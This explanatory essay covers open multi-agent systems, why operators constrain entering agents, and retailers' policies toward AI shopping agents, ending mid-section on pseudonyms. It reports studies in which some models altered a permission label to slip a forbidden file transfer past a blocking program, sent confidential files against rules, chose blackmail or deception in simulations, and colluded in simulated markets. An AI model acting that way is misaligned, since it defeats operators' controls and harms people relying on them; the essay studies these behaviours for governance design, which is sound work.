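# Why open multi-agent systems restrict the behaviour of the agents that enter them

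## Open systems and agents of unknown origin

An open multi-agent system is a computer system in which software agents from different makers interact. The usual example is an electronic market, where a buyer's program and a seller's program, written by people who have never met, agree on a price and complete a sale. The market's operator did not write these programs and usually cannot look inside them. Operators therefore set conditions for taking part that limit what an agent may do once it is in. Computer scientists have studied such systems since the early 1980s. How far to restrict the agents became a commercial question in 2025 and 2026, when people began sending agents built on language models to do their shopping.

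An agent here is a program that chooses its own actions in pursuit of goals, usually on behalf of a person or an organisation. In a multi-agent system, several agents share an environment, and the result of one agent's action depends partly on what the others do. Artikis and Pitt, in *Specifying Open Agent Systems*, restate a formal definition by the computer scientists Moses and Tennenholtz. It has $n$ agents, a set $W$ of possible states of the system and a set $A$ of actions. For each agent $i$, a function $Able_i$ gives the actions that $i$ is physically capable of in each state. A transition function $T$ takes the current state, the action of every agent and any input each agent receives from outside, and returns the next state. The full definition also includes a relation for each agent that captures what it knows. A plan for agent $i$ is a function $Ch_i$ from states to actions. The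 only requirement is that the agent can perform the action it chooses, so $Ch_i(w) \in Able_i(w)$ in every state $w$.

The builder of a platform determines the states, the available actions and their effects. But whoever writes an agent writes its plan $Ch_i$, and a system's openness depends largely on who that is.

### An auction house

In an auction house that runs entirely on software, for example, an agent passes through registration, then the auction, then payment. Registration makes the agent a customer, which then becomes a seller if it offers goods and a buyer if it bids. An auctioneer opens each sale, takes the bids and declares the winner.

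One of the customers, agent A, acts for someone who wants to replace an old table but cannot afford a new one until the old one has sold. A therefore has to be both a seller and a buyer. If A wins the new table first and nobody buys the old one, A owes the auction house money it does not have.

The auction house keeps order through roles, norms and sanctions. A role is a position in the system, such as buyer or auctioneer, whose objectives, rights and norms are the same whichever agent fills it. A norm is an obligation, prohibition or permission that applies under stated conditions; for example, a buyer who wins must pay. A sanction is a consequence that the system attaches to breaking a norm, such as the loss of a deposit.

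### What makes a system open

Hewitt and de Jong (1982), in *Open Systems*, expected computer applications to grow out of communication between subsystems that different people had developed separately. They attributed the separate development to competition, different goals and responsibilities, economics, and geographical distance. Such a system has no global objects, meaning objects that every part shares and can refer to. The parts share only the ability to communicate, and each keeps changing. Hewitt and de Jong worried mainly about conceptual disparity. For example, two programs can exchange messages about a "delivered" table while one counts delivery from dispatch and the other from arrival.

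Later authors put more weight on the competition and the different goals. Artikis and Sergot, in *Executable Specification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, call a system open if it has three characteristics, and Artikis and Pitt use the same ones:

- The internal architectures of the members are not publicly known.
- The members do not necessarily share a notion of global utility, that is, a single measure of how well the whole system is doing which all of them try to raise.
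- Nobody can predict the members' behaviour and interactions in advance.

Each of these removes something a designer might otherwise have relied on, but none implies that the agents are hostile or even that they disagree.

Because an agent's internals are hidden, the operator can only infer what it believes or intends from what it does. Artikis and Sergot therefore write their rules only about externally observable behaviour. The auction house can require that each bid exceed the previous one, but it can't usefully require bidders to sincerely intend to pay, because it has no way to check. Agents also have private rules from their own designers, which may differ from the system's. In Artikis and Sergot's example, the market permits a merchant agent to quote any price, but the agent's designer forbids it to quote below cost.

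Because the agents have no common utility, an agent may break the rules to reach its own goals. It may also break them by mistake, and the operator often cannot tell whether a breach was deliberate. The main example in Artikis and Sergot is a variation of NetBill, a protocol for buying and selling digital information over the internet. A merchant in NetBill may over-advertise its goods, and a consumer may send a payment order that does not clear, which could easily happen without any ill will.

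Unpredictability follows partly from the other two characteristics, but it also arises from the interaction between agents. Whether A can pay for the new table depends on how much the old one sells for, which depends on bidders whose budgets and plans A cannot see either. Even someone who had read all of A's code would not know how A will fare at the auction.

Many authors instead call a system open when agents may enter or leave it at any time. Artikis and Sergot leave entry and exit to a separate procedure for applying, joining and withdrawing, and they count a system as open whatever that procedure looks like. For them, five rival firms whose agents trade in a fixed group form an open system, though it isn't open under the other definition. A company that starts and stops its own worker programs by the hour has a system that is open only under the other definition, because all the agents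 are its own. The systems that cause the most difficulty have both features. From here on, "open system" means one that agents built by other people can enter and leave while it runs.

### Closed, decentralised, open source

In a closed system, one designer or team writes every agent. Davidsson and Johansson describe the typical case in the *Proceedings of the Symposium on Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (AISB, 2005). A team of developers divides a complex problem among agents it has designed to solve the problem together, and no external agent can join. The team knows all the agents before the system starts and can assume that they are benevolent towards one another. Davidsson and Johansson thought that the large majority of multi-agent systems at the time were of this kind.

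A single designer can remove conflicts between roles before anything runs. Suppose one firm wrote the whole auction house, including the customers' agents. Sellers want high prices and buyers want low ones, but the firm can decide in advance how to set the price. It can also make every agent sell before buying and leave out any code for bidding on one's own goods, so Agent A's difficulty never comes up. The operator of an open auction house can still choose the order of the sales, but it cannot edit the agents, so its design work has to go into the rules and the environment. Artikis and Sergot see some advantage in doing that work early. Agents that know the rules beforehand can plan around conflicts, and their owners can use the rules to decide whether to send an agent.

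Closed systems can also contain bad agents, but the team that wrote them can repair their code. The operator of an open system cannot do this with agents that other people wrote.

Openness concerns who made the agents and whose goals they serve. It is sometimes confused with decentralisation, which concerns where decisions get made. *Markets and Computation* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) proposes that programs trade processor time and storage with one another, with prices replacing a central plan. It describes markets as especially suitable for open systems, in which the software serves different owners with different goals. It also considers the case in which one person is the final user and owns all the machines, so that the currency only circulates within the system. If that person also wrote all the programs, the system is decentralised but closed. The auction house is open but centralised,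 because anyone's agent may apply, while a single register lists the customers and a single auctioneer declares each sale.

Open source means that the public may read and reuse a program's code, which is a separate matter from whether a system is open. A closed system can be entirely open source, and an open system will often consist of agents whose owners keep the code secret. Publishing an agent's code would not tell the auction house everything it wants to know, because the code need not include the owner's private instructions, such as the most A may pay for a table.

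### Davidsson's four classes

In 2001, Davidsson proposed a finer division of systems than open and closed, which Davidsson and Johansson later used to examine how much order each kind of system can be expected to have. They define artificial societies as collections of software entities that interact for some purpose, possibly under common norms. They compare four classes of these societies for openness, flexibility, stability and "trustfulness", which is roughly how far members and users can rely on the system.

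In an open society, anyone may add an agent without restriction, and an agent joins simply by starting to interact. Davidsson and Johansson give the example of the World Wide Web, with browsers and servers as its agents. Nobody can list the members or check whether they keep to any rules. Davidsson and Johansson do not count the World Wide Web Consortium as an owner because it cannot impose constraints on the whole Web.

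In a semi-open society, an institution controls which agents may enter. An agent that wants to join promises the institution that it will follow the society's constraints, and the institution decides whether the agent is trustworthy and eligible. Kazaa, a file-sharing service, was one example. Users could run Kazaa's own program or another that followed the same protocols, but the program had to connect to a central server before it could access anyone's files.

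Outside agents cannot enter a semi-closed society, but an outsider can ask the society to create an agent of a predefined type, which then works inside on the outsider's behalf. Davidsson and Johansson describe a prototype for last-minute holiday tickets. The customer enters a date, a destination and a maximum price, and an agent on the provider's server searches the databases until it finds a match. It then books the ticket or asks the customer for confirmation. The provider knows everything such an agent can do. Davidsson and Johansson raise but do not answer the question of who is responsible for the agent's actions.

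Closed societies are the single-team systems described above.

| Class | Who may join | Openness | Flexibility | Stability and trustfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Any agent, without conditions | Highest | Highest | Very hard to achieve |
| Semi-open | Any agent that the gatekeeper accepts | Slightly below open | Above semi-closed | Much better than open |
| Semi-closed | Anyone, through an agent of a predefined type | Almost that of semi-open | Below semi-open | Better than semi-open |
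| Closed | No outside agent | Very little | Very little | Strong |

Davidsson and Johansson support the ranking with examples, not measurements, and a badly run closed system could be less reliable than a well-run semi-open one. Their reasons are sound but limited. The owner of a closed society knows its agents at design time. With a gatekeeper or predefined agents, the owner knows them at run time, and in a fully open society nobody knows them at any stage. The semi-closed case also shows why openness and flexibility need separate columns, since anyone can have an agent there but not an unusual one.

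Davidsson and Johansson conclude that the more open a society is, the more it depends on the agents' owners and designers for good behaviour, and the less its operator can do to ensure it. In a fully open society, mechanisms to enforce norms would probably have to be very complex, if they are possible at all. In a semi-closed society, the operator chooses the types of agent, so much of the work of ensuring good behaviour is done before the agents start. Restricting unknown agents is therefore most pressing in semi-open societies, where someone can set rules but cannot see the agents' internals, whatever the agents promise on entry. The auction house is a semi-open society, which agents enter by registering.

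### Shops that language-model agents visit

Retailers built online shops for people, but agents have begun to visit them too. In the autumn of 2026, retailers were still deciding which agents to admit, and they had taken different kinds of approach.

Walmart admits outside shopping agents under certain conditions. The Indian Express' *AI shopping agents could threaten Amazon and Walmart’s ad business* reports that Walmart introduced the infrastructure for this on 21 October 2026. When a shopper uses an agent, Walmart creates a profile for the agent and links it to the shopper's account, and the shopper can approve purchases or set a spending limit. This arrangement is close to a semi-open society. The arrangement for shoppers who come through Google's Gemini is closer to a semi-closed one. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* reports that Gemini can show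 Walmart's products, but Walmart's own agent, Sparky, takes over the basket once the shopper has picked an item.

Amazon has blocked outside agents where it could. In September 2026 it blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, saying that Muse appeared to have entered the store without authorisation and kept customers' credentials. Amazon offers shoppers its own assistant, Alexa for Shopping. It also won a court order in March against Comet, the shopping agent of the AI company Perplexity, but an appeals court overturned the order in August and the case continues, The Indian Express reports. The policy may not last, as Amazon's chief executive has indicated that the company could work with outside agents on suitable commercial terms, according to NDTV Profit's *Black Friday's AI Paradox*.

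eBay is the nearest of these to the auction house. Its user agreement prohibits agents that buy on a person's behalf unless eBay has given permission, as Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* notes. The same article suggests that the web at large no longer fits Davidsson and Johansson's picture of a society without gatekeepers. Cloudflare, a company whose services stand between many websites and their visitors, now blocks agents by default on pages with advertisements for domains that have joined it since 15 September 2026, though the site's owner can change the setting.

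These shops show all three characteristics of openness. A retailer cannot see how Muse decides what to buy. The retailer's interests also differ from the shopper's, since brands pay Walmart and Amazon to promote products to people who browse, and an agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable kettle threatens that income. The agent's behaviour is also hard to predict. In a study reported by NDTV Profit, the payment company Visa tested 22 AI models from 12 laboratories as shopping agents. They failed in about 43% of runs, and in more than half of those failures the agent bought something that did not match the customer's stated requirements. Even an agent's own principal may therefore not know what it will buy, although these failures towards the customer do not show how often agents break a shop's rules.

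## The argument for enforced constraints, premise by premise

Walmart, Amazon and eBay each decide which shopping agents to let in and what those agents may do there. Computer scientists had made a general case for such restrictions long before, mostly with auctions and companies in mind. The case has five premises:

1. The operator of an open system cannot inspect or reprogram the entrants, meaning the outside agents that have joined it or ask to join.
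2. Entrants may have goals that conflict with one another's or with the system's purpose, or they may be bad at what they do.
3. The system achieves its purpose only if agents carry out its roles.
4. The operator can govern only the entrants' outward behaviour.
5. Somebody is able to enforce rules about that behaviour.

The conclusion is that the system needs explicit, enforced constraints. Enforcement here means any way of making a norm effective. The operator can build the system so that agents cannot break the norm, or leave breaches possible and attach a consequence to them.

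Dignum, Meyer and colleagues (2002), in *An Organization-oriented Model for Agent Societies*, come close to stating the whole argument. They assume that other people design the agents, and treat each agent as a black box. The society's designer therefore cannot rely on the agents' beliefs and intentions to include the society's norms, and has to write the norms down. An agent takes on a role to further its own goals and may not know what the society is for, so its behaviour may depart from the design. Norms, rules and sanctions are the designer's only means of preventing this. When the society accepts an agent for a role, the two make a contract, which Dignum and colleagues compare to a labour contract. The agent commits to the role's goals and constraints, and the society can penalise it for performing the role incorrectly.

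d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, in *Communicating Open Systems*, start from similar assumptions. Different people build the agents, in different programming languages, to act for different parties. Their answer is an electronic institution, which is software that mediates all interaction between agents according to explicit roles and rules. Their main example is a Spanish fish market, an auction house with rules on who may trade, how sellers present and deliver the fish, and how buyers and sellers honour their commitments. The software cannot control what goes on inside an agent, but it filters what the agent attempts. A bid below the previous one simply has no effect.

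Noriega explains in *Fencing the Open Fields* that designers of multi-agent systems usually settle how the agents will interact while building them, or have some access to the agents' reasoning. When a system is open to unknown agents, designers have neither option and may have to borrow devices that people use to regulate one another. Noriega compares an institution to a fenced plot in an open field, where agents can deal with each other on safe and level ground.

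### Hidden workings and private goals

Language models have made the first premise stronger. The maker of an older agent could keep its code secret but could at least read it. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) contrasts the expert systems of the 1980s, whose developers could trace each step of reasoning, with language models, whose knowledge lies in billions of numerical weights that nobody can easily interpret. A model can use a fact stated in a message during that session, but giving it a lasting new belief requires costly retraining. An auction house therefore cannot install its rules in a visiting agent, even if the agent's owner agrees.

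Operators have some choice about how much remains hidden. Noriega describes MASFIT, a system that let remote buyers and their software agents bid in Catalan fish markets. The firm behind it offered ready-made bidding agents with adjustable settings, and a kit for buyers who wanted to supply their own decision-making. If a market accepted only the ready-made agents, its operator would know how every bidding agent worked, but buyers could not use any strategy that the settings did not allow.

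Someone might object that the first two premises exaggerate how little an operator knows in 2026. Many agents run on models that a few large companies train to refuse fraud and follow reasonable instructions. If the training works, the auction house can expect decent behaviour from an agent it has never seen.

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) provides some experimental support for this. In the experiment, a planning agent received a confidential file belonging to an organisation called Alpha. The agent could complete its task inside Alpha or send the file to a specialist at another organisation, Beta. Alpha's rule forbade sending the file without approval or an authorised removal of the sensitive content. The payoff for sending it to Beta stayed at 10, while the payoff for the internal route was lowered in steps from 10 to 2. The agent could still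 ask for approval, which had a payoff of 9. Four models went through 384 episodes under each of six arrangements.

Agents that were not told about the restriction sent the file improperly in 12.0% of episodes. A brief statement of the rule reduced this to 7.0%. A detailed statement reduced it to zero, and the agents never attempted a forbidden transfer. The most reliable blocking program also kept violations at zero, but it stopped attempts in 51 episodes. So at least in this setting, a detailed instruction prevented violations as well as a blocking program did.

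The experimenter wrote the rule directly into the agent's instructions, but an auction house can only publish its rules and hope that visiting agents give them enough weight. An agent's owner writes its instructions, and may have told it to get the table by any means. If the auction house doesn't know where an agent came from, it doesn't know the agent's instructions or its training.

The training also made a difference. One of the blocking programs relied on a permission label that the agent could alter. DeepSeek V3.2 got a forbidden transfer past it in 18 of the 24 episodes where this was possible, and Mistral Small 4 did so in four. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 Mini never did. An operator that doesn't know which model an entrant uses can't predict which of these behaviours to expect. All four are small or older models, and newer ones might do better or worse.

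Good training would not guarantee competence either. The models in Visa's shopping tests often failed their customers even though nobody had asked them to misbehave. And if many entrants run on the same model, they may all make the same mistake. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, points out that one flaw can recur identically in every copy of an agent. This has no real equivalent in a workforce of people who think independently.

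Safety training therefore gives an operator reason to expect fewer violations from the average entrant, but much less reassurance about any particular one.

### How much depends on the roles

An auction needs an auctioneer, and a sale falls through if the buyer does not pay. Dignum and colleagues' method accounts for this dependence by having the designer start from the society's purpose and work out which roles it requires. It doesn't matter which agent fills a role, provided that some agent does. They distinguish facilitation roles, which keep the society running, from operational roles, which carry out its business. Trusted agents usually play the facilitation roles. An auction house, for example, might run its own auctioneer and register and leave the buying and selling to entrants.

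The auction house then depends on entrants only for the operational roles, and on some of those more than others. If 20 of 100 registered buyers never bid, the auction goes ahead with slightly less competition, but if one winner refuses to pay, a seller loses a sale even though other bidders would gladly have bought the item.

Some systems can keep running even when many of their agents do nothing useful. Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026 and had more than 770,000 registered agents within about a week. According to studies collected in *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026), only about 12% of those agents were active over a three-week period, about 93% of comments received no reply, and agents that tried to solve a task together succeeded 6.7% of the time. The site kept running, and Meta bought it in March.

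A forum can tolerate this because an unanswered comment barely affects the other members. The third premise is therefore strong for roles such as payment, where one agent's failure spoils another's transaction, and weak for roles where an agent merely fails to respond. Dignum and colleagues had businesses in mind, whose owners want stability and some predictability, but the owner of a discussion site may want neither.

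Moltbook is still poor evidence that forums can do without constraints. The figures cover only a few weeks, and Ruan has no stricter forum to compare it with. Low activity shows only that the site can function with inactive members, and members who deceive or attack others are a different problem, even on a forum.

### Rules for outward behaviour

The fourth premise follows largely from the first. An auction house that cannot inspect an agent's internal workings can still reject its bid or keep its deposit, but it cannot give the agent the goal of paying. Language models complicate this slightly because they read the rules. In a second experiment by Abdullah X, four agents requested shares of a common resource under a fixed cap, and they requested different amounts when they knew the size of the cap than when they did not. An operator can influence such an agent's choices by publishing a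 rule, at least while the text is in the agent's context, but it still has to observe the agent's behaviour to find out whether the rule worked.

The cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi raised a deeper difficulty, which Dignum and colleagues report. He defines social control as action by some agents to make others conform to a norm, and social order as a pattern of interaction that is neither accidental nor chaotic. He argues that control is not enough to produce order among autonomous agents, because their interactions have effects that nobody intended and no norm covers.

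An auction could go wrong in this way without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose most of the bidders run on the same model, and each independently concludes that it is better not to push up the price. Every bid is valid and every buyer pays, but the tables sell for a fraction of their value, and after a few weeks the sellers take their furniture elsewhere. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which language-model agents did something similar in simulated markets, dividing up goods or competing less without being told to.

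Dignum and colleagues accept Castelfranchi's point. They call the order a designer plans fictive, because real agents will bring their own goals into it. Their framework therefore has separate models for the intended roles, the agents that take them on, and the interactions that occur. In the interaction model, agents can make contracts the designer did not foresee.

These points weaken any claim that enforcement is sufficient, though they don't refute the premise that an operator can govern only outward behaviour. An operator could enforce all its rules perfectly and still have a bad market, so it also has to watch the overall result and be willing to change the rules. Some of the order may have to come from reputation or from conventions that develop among the agents.

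### Who is in a position to enforce

The early authors hardly discuss the fifth premise because they build it into their systems. In Dignum and colleagues' model, the society has owners who decide its purpose. d'Inverno and colleagues assume a platform that every message passes through. The open internet may have no such owner or platform.

Reid and colleagues classify deployments by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents have in common:

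- Under singular governance, one organisation runs all the agents and can change any of them.
- Under federated governance, several organisations share a set of rules, which they have agreed among themselves or accepted from a mediating party. Each controls only its own agents.
- In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. By default they distrust one another, and each has to verify what the other does.

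The auction has federated governance, with the auction house as the mediating party. The house can enforce its rules inside the auction, but A might also agree to buy a table from a seller's agent on the open web. If the table never arrives, A's owner may have nobody to complain to.

Even with someone in charge, the usual deterrents may not work. Reid and colleagues observe that threats such as dismissal or liability do not apply to agents, whose identities are transient. An agent that loses its account may be able to return under a new identity. They conclude that each agent needs an identifiable party who answers for what it does. Sanctions can then target a person or company that has reason to care about them.

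Rules can be enforced locally without a central authority. Walmart, for example, does not govern the Web but can refuse an order. Noriega compares this to fencing a plot in a field that nobody owns, and much of the commerce between agents may take place in such enclosed areas. For dealings outside them, Reid and colleagues look to what they call polycentric governance, in which participants voluntarily adopt common standards and build shared infrastructure, such as identity registries. This depends on enough participants joining, and the incentive to join is weakest for those with the most to hide.

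The fifth premise thus limits where the conclusion is useful. Agents that deal with strangers on public infrastructure may need enforced rules most, but recommending enforcement is of little use until somebody can carry it out.

### OpenClaw and Moltbook

OpenClaw and the services around it are a hard case for the argument, because they grew very large with few enforced constraints. OpenClaw is an open-source program, public since late 2025, for running one's own AI agent. Users run it on their own computers or rented servers, choose a language model for it, and can extend it with "skills", which are packages from a community registry called ClawHub. Ruan estimates from downloads and web traffic that there are over 2 million monthly users, and counts Moltbook as part of the same ecosystem.

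Joining was easy. Anyone could set up an agent, and as Reid and colleagues note, private users do not need a risk department's approval. Anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish a skill. Some technology existed for establishing an agent's identity, but Ruan found no working credential standards and no criteria for which agents could belong.

There were some constraints. ClawHub scanned skills for malware and automatically hid those that crossed a threshold, and OpenClaw's developers published security advisories and fixed faults in the program. However, ClawHub had no penalty milder than hiding a skill, and publishers had no formal way to appeal the decision.

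In an April 2026 audit, Ruan tried to measure what was missing. The audit was based on a theory by the sociologist Talcott Parsons, who held that any lasting society must secure resources, pursue collective goals, integrate its members and preserve its values. Ruan divided each function into four, giving 16 institutions, and asked four yes-or-no questions about each: whether it has the necessary infrastructure, whether it actively operates, whether it coordinates with the other institutions, and whether it rests on stated values or principles. A "yes" required public documentation, evidence of use, and a purpose specific to governance.

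| Question | Institutions with a "yes" |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 9 of 16 |
| Active operation | 3 of 16 |
| Coordination with other institutions | 0 of 16 |
| Stated values or principles | 0 of 16 |

The total is 12 out of 64, or 19%, with a range of 11 to 19 under stricter and looser scoring. Ruan compares the whole ecosystem to plumbing that no institution operates, and the part that deals with membership, enforcement and disputes to a city that has police but no courts.

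Two researchers scored the ecosystem independently and largely agreed, so the scores probably don't reflect one person's idiosyncrasies. Their agreement doesn't show that an agent society needs all 64 items, though, and a checklist based on a theory of human societies was always likely to show gaps in a project a few months old. Ruan calls the demand for all 16 institutions a design recommendation that nobody has confirmed empirically, and says it would lose force if some ecosystem sustained cooperation and human alignment with fewer than eight of the institutions.

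The documented harm is stronger evidence than the score. Ruan lists three incidents and attributes them all to missing institutions, but some support the argument much better than others.

In an attack known as ClawHavoc, outsiders placed 1,184 malicious skills in the ClawHub registry. The case fits the argument well because ClawHub could not know the publishers' intentions, other users relied on the skills, and ClawHub could refuse or remove them. In response, ClawHub partnered with a malware-scanning service. By March 2026, after a clean-up, about 3,500 of the more than 10,700 skills ever published were active.

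Moltbook also left a database unsecured, exposing 1.5 million access tokens, which agents use to identify themselves to a service. This was the operator's mistake, and no norm for the agents would have prevented it. Giving such an operator more power over its members would not obviously have made them safer. If anything, the breach is a reason to constrain operators.

Finally, the security company SecurityScorecard found more than 135,000 OpenClaw installations exposed to the public internet in 82 countries. Their owners had set them up independently, so there was no gatekeeper to refuse them entry. The fifth premise fails in this case, and the remedy is probably safer default settings or law.

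The case gives the argument limited support. A weak entry condition left the registry open to harm from strangers, and the registry responded with more enforcement. But OpenClaw and its services did not collapse, and one case cannot show how many of the missing institutions would have been worth having.

### The argument restated for language models

Pierucci and colleagues revive the older argument from a different starting point. Dignum and colleagues worried about agents that other people had built, whereas Pierucci and colleagues believe that even a model's own developer cannot be sure of its goals. Training may give a model unintended goals, and a capable model may set its safety training aside when the rules get in its way. They add that agents which behave well individually can drift into collusion when they interact. If they are right, the argument applies to closed systems too, and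 a firm that wrote every agent in its auction house would still need enforcement.

The proposed solution is a "governance graph", a public record of the standings an agent can have, such as active, warned, fined or suspended. It also records which observed behaviour moves an agent from one standing to another. A monitoring component compares the agents' actions with published rules, and another imposes the sanctions. None of this requires access to the model. A companion paper tests the idea on pricing agents in a simulated market.

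Pierucci and colleagues also make the words "explicit" and "enforced" more precise, using a grammar of rules by the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom. In this grammar, "A buyer who wins must pay within an hour" is only a norm, because it states who must do what and when, but no penalty. Adding an "or else", such as "or lose the deposit", makes it a rule. Pierucci and colleagues argue that training and prompts supply norms, which a model may override under pressure, whereas the governance graph supplies the "or else".

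The mathematics is short. Let $a$ be the combination of actions that all the agents choose, and let $u_i(a)$ be agent $i$'s payoff from it. With a sanction $S_i(a)$, which is zero for an agent that complies, the payoff becomes

$$u_i^I(a) = u_i(a) - S_i(a).$$

Now suppose that everyone complies, and let $\Delta u_i$ be the most that agent $i$ could gain by being the only one to deviate. If every deviation costs the agent an amount $S$, and

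$$S > \max_i \Delta u_i,$$

then no agent can gain by breaking the rules alone. Universal compliance is a Nash equilibrium, meaning a state in which nobody does better by changing only their own behaviour.

Suppose that A wins a table for €300 and then sees an identical one elsewhere for €220. A would gain €80 by refusing to pay, so a deposit of more than €80 would give it a reason to pay. The sanction works without access to A's internals, but the auction house needs some idea of A's private gains to set the right amount, and it does not know about the other table. To be safe, it could require a deposit of the full €300, since A cannot save more than the price by refusing to pay. But A's owner cannot afford the new table until the old one has sold, so A could not put down the deposit and enter the auction.

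The proof also assumes that the house detects every breach. If it caught only half of them, the deposit would have to exceed twice the gain. A Nash equilibrium rules out only deviations by a single agent. Bidders who broke the rules together might each gain more than $\Delta u_i$, so the proof does not rule out collusion, which is one of the framework's main concerns.

Pierucci and colleagues base their distrust of training partly on simulations in which leading models of 2025 chose blackmail or deception when it served their goal, sometimes while acknowledging that this broke the rules. These tests show that some models can do this under pressure, but not how often ordinary agents do it. Abdullah X's results are also some evidence against the claim that prompts are unreliable, because the detailed instruction prevented every attempt without threatening a sanction. But the tasks were short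 and well defined, and nobody was trying to talk the agent out of the rule. An operator dealing with strangers' agents would be safer assuming that instructions help but should not be relied on alone.

### How many constraints, and of what kind

Where all five premises hold, they support enforcing at least some constraints, above all on roles such as paying, where one agent's failure harms another. They don't favour either a few rules or many. An auction house whose only enforced rule was that buyers lodge a small deposit might satisfy the conclusion, and so would one with 200 rules dictating when and how much each agent could bid.

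The argument is also compatible with different kinds of constraint. Dignum and colleagues rely mainly on contracts and penalties, and expect agents to depart from the plan sometimes. In the institution described by d'Inverno and colleagues, actions that the rules do not allow have no effect.

Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that governance graphs have no standard design. With only two standings, active and suspended, the rules are easy to understand, but a small pricing error can bring the same penalty as systematic manipulation. This may deter cautious agents from legitimate behaviour, while bolder ones treat an occasional suspension as routine. More standings allow milder responses, but they are harder to set correctly and harder for agents to follow. Adding institutions one at a time is also risky. Ruan warns that a system that introduces membership rules before an appeals process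 could exclude agents that have done nothing wrong and leave them no way to contest the decision.

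## Keeping a boundary: admission, identity and exit

An operator must know who the members are before it can apply any other membership rule. The boundary of an open system is the set of rules for who is a member, how an agent becomes one and how it stops being one. In the auction house, only registered buyers have a duty to pay for what they win, so the register determines whom the rules bind. It also determines who may use shared resources, such as the catalogue and the auctioneer's time, and whom the house can sanction. The house can suspend an account or keep a deposit, but a program that bids without registering has neither.

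The best-known statement of the idea is in Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990), which studied communities that had shared pastures, forests and irrigation systems for centuries without ruining them. The first design principle she drew from these cases is that there should be clear boundaries around both the resource and the group of people who may take from it. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, regulations of 1483 denied outsiders who bought land there any right in the common pasture. Ostrom argues that members have little incentive to limit their own use if outsiders can take what the members leave.

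This applies only partly to an auction house. A cow eats grass that no other cow can then eat, whereas an extra bidder usually helps the sellers. But careless outsiders can use up people's confidence in the auction. People trade with strangers there because few winners default, and each default makes the next seller a little more wary. Another difference is that Törbel's villagers made their own rules, whereas a company decides who may enter its shop and may keep agents out for reasons that do nothing for its customers.

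### How a gatekeeper admits an agent

OperA, a framework for specifying agent organisations that grew out of Dignum and colleagues' model, gives the work of admission to a gatekeeper. Outside agents may fill most roles, but the organisation's own designer programs the gatekeeper. Its basic protocol has four steps:

1. The agent asks for a role. Agent A, say, asks to be a buyer.
2. The gatekeeper asks whether A has each of the capabilities that the role requires, such as reading the current price, sending a bid and making a payment.
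3. A answers yes or no to each question.
4. If A has all the capabilities, the gatekeeper tells it that it now holds the role. Otherwise the gatekeeper refuses.

A designer can write the strict version of this as a norm on the gatekeeper itself:

$$F_{gatekeeper}\big(admitted(a, r) \;\big|\; \exists c \in cap(r) : c \notin cap(a)\big)$$

Here $F$ means "forbidden" and the bar means "if". The gatekeeper must not admit agent $a$ to role $r$ if the role requires any capability $c$ that the agent lacks.

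A strict norm is easy to apply, and applicants can predict the result, but it also turns away agents that would have done well. If an auction house requires that every buyer can handle sealed bids, it will refuse an agent that only understands open bidding, even on a day when no sale uses sealed bids.

The gatekeeper could relax the norm by requiring only a minimum number of capabilities, perhaps four out of five. This would work poorly for an auction because it treats the capabilities as interchangeable, so an agent that can do everything except pay would be admitted. Requiring a short list of essential capabilities instead avoids that problem.

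The gatekeeper could also offer a different role. OperA's developers tested their ideas on simulated robots that collect coloured blocks. A robot that cannot recognise colours cannot search for the right blocks, but may be able to deliver blocks that others have found. Similarly, the house could admit Agent A as a seller straight away and as a buyer once its old table has sold.

Finally, several agents could fill one role as a team, provided that they have all the capabilities it requires between them. OperA's developers left this for later research. An auction house that allowed such teams would have to decide which team member owes the money.

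In OperA, an agent must keep the capabilities its role requires for as long as it holds the role. A buyer whose payment service stops working halfway through an auction is therefore in breach, even if it answered every question truthfully when it joined.

### Checking the answers

The protocol described so far does not check the applicant's answers, so a dishonest agent can answer yes. OperA's developers list five ways to check them, which differ a good deal in what they establish.

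| Check | What it can establish | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate from a third party | A body that the house trusts has tested the agent | Someone must run such a body, and the result goes out of date |
| Trial run | The agent can do the task under trial conditions | Delay, and a realistic practice auction |
| Reputation | How earlier dealings under the same name turned out | Shared records, which newcomers don't have |
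| Verification of the code | The program has a certain property in every situation that the checker models | The owner must hand over the code, and the analysis is difficult |
| Monitoring after admission | How the agent behaves in the role | Constant observation, and the first offence has already happened |

A certificate is the most convenient option for the house, because another body tests the agent before it applies. But an agent's owner can change its model or instructions the day after the test, so a certificate for an agent built on a language model is only useful if it states which version the body tested.

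OperA's developers thought code verification was probably the least attractive of the five, and language models have made it even less attractive. An analyst might prove that the program around the model never sends a bid above a set limit. That proof would be useful, but it would not cover the model's behaviour below the limit.

Trial runs can quickly expose an agent that fails often, but it takes many more of them to show that an agent rarely fails. If an agent fails a fraction $p$ of its tasks and the trials are independent, its chance of passing $n$ trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. An agent that failed 43% of the time, the overall rate in Visa's shopping tests, would pass five in a row only about 6% of the time. An agent that fails 10% of the time would pass 20 in a row about 12% of the time. Being 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in a hundred tasks would take about 300 trials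 without a failure.

These checks only test what an agent can do. An agent that can pay may still decide not to, and one that intends to cheat has good reason to behave well during a trial. Only monitoring shows what it does with real money at stake. The auction house would probably do well to require a certificate or a short trial, then set a low spending limit while it watches the first few sales. It can use what it has seen when the agent next applies, as long as it recognises the agent.

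### Expelled agents under new names

Recognising an agent is difficult when it can freely change its name. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick modelled this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In each round of their model, many players meet in random pairs and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Players can see the record attached to a name, but anyone can replace their name with a new one. A cheat can therefore escape a bad record, and other players cannot tell an honest newcomer from a cheat who has just changed names.

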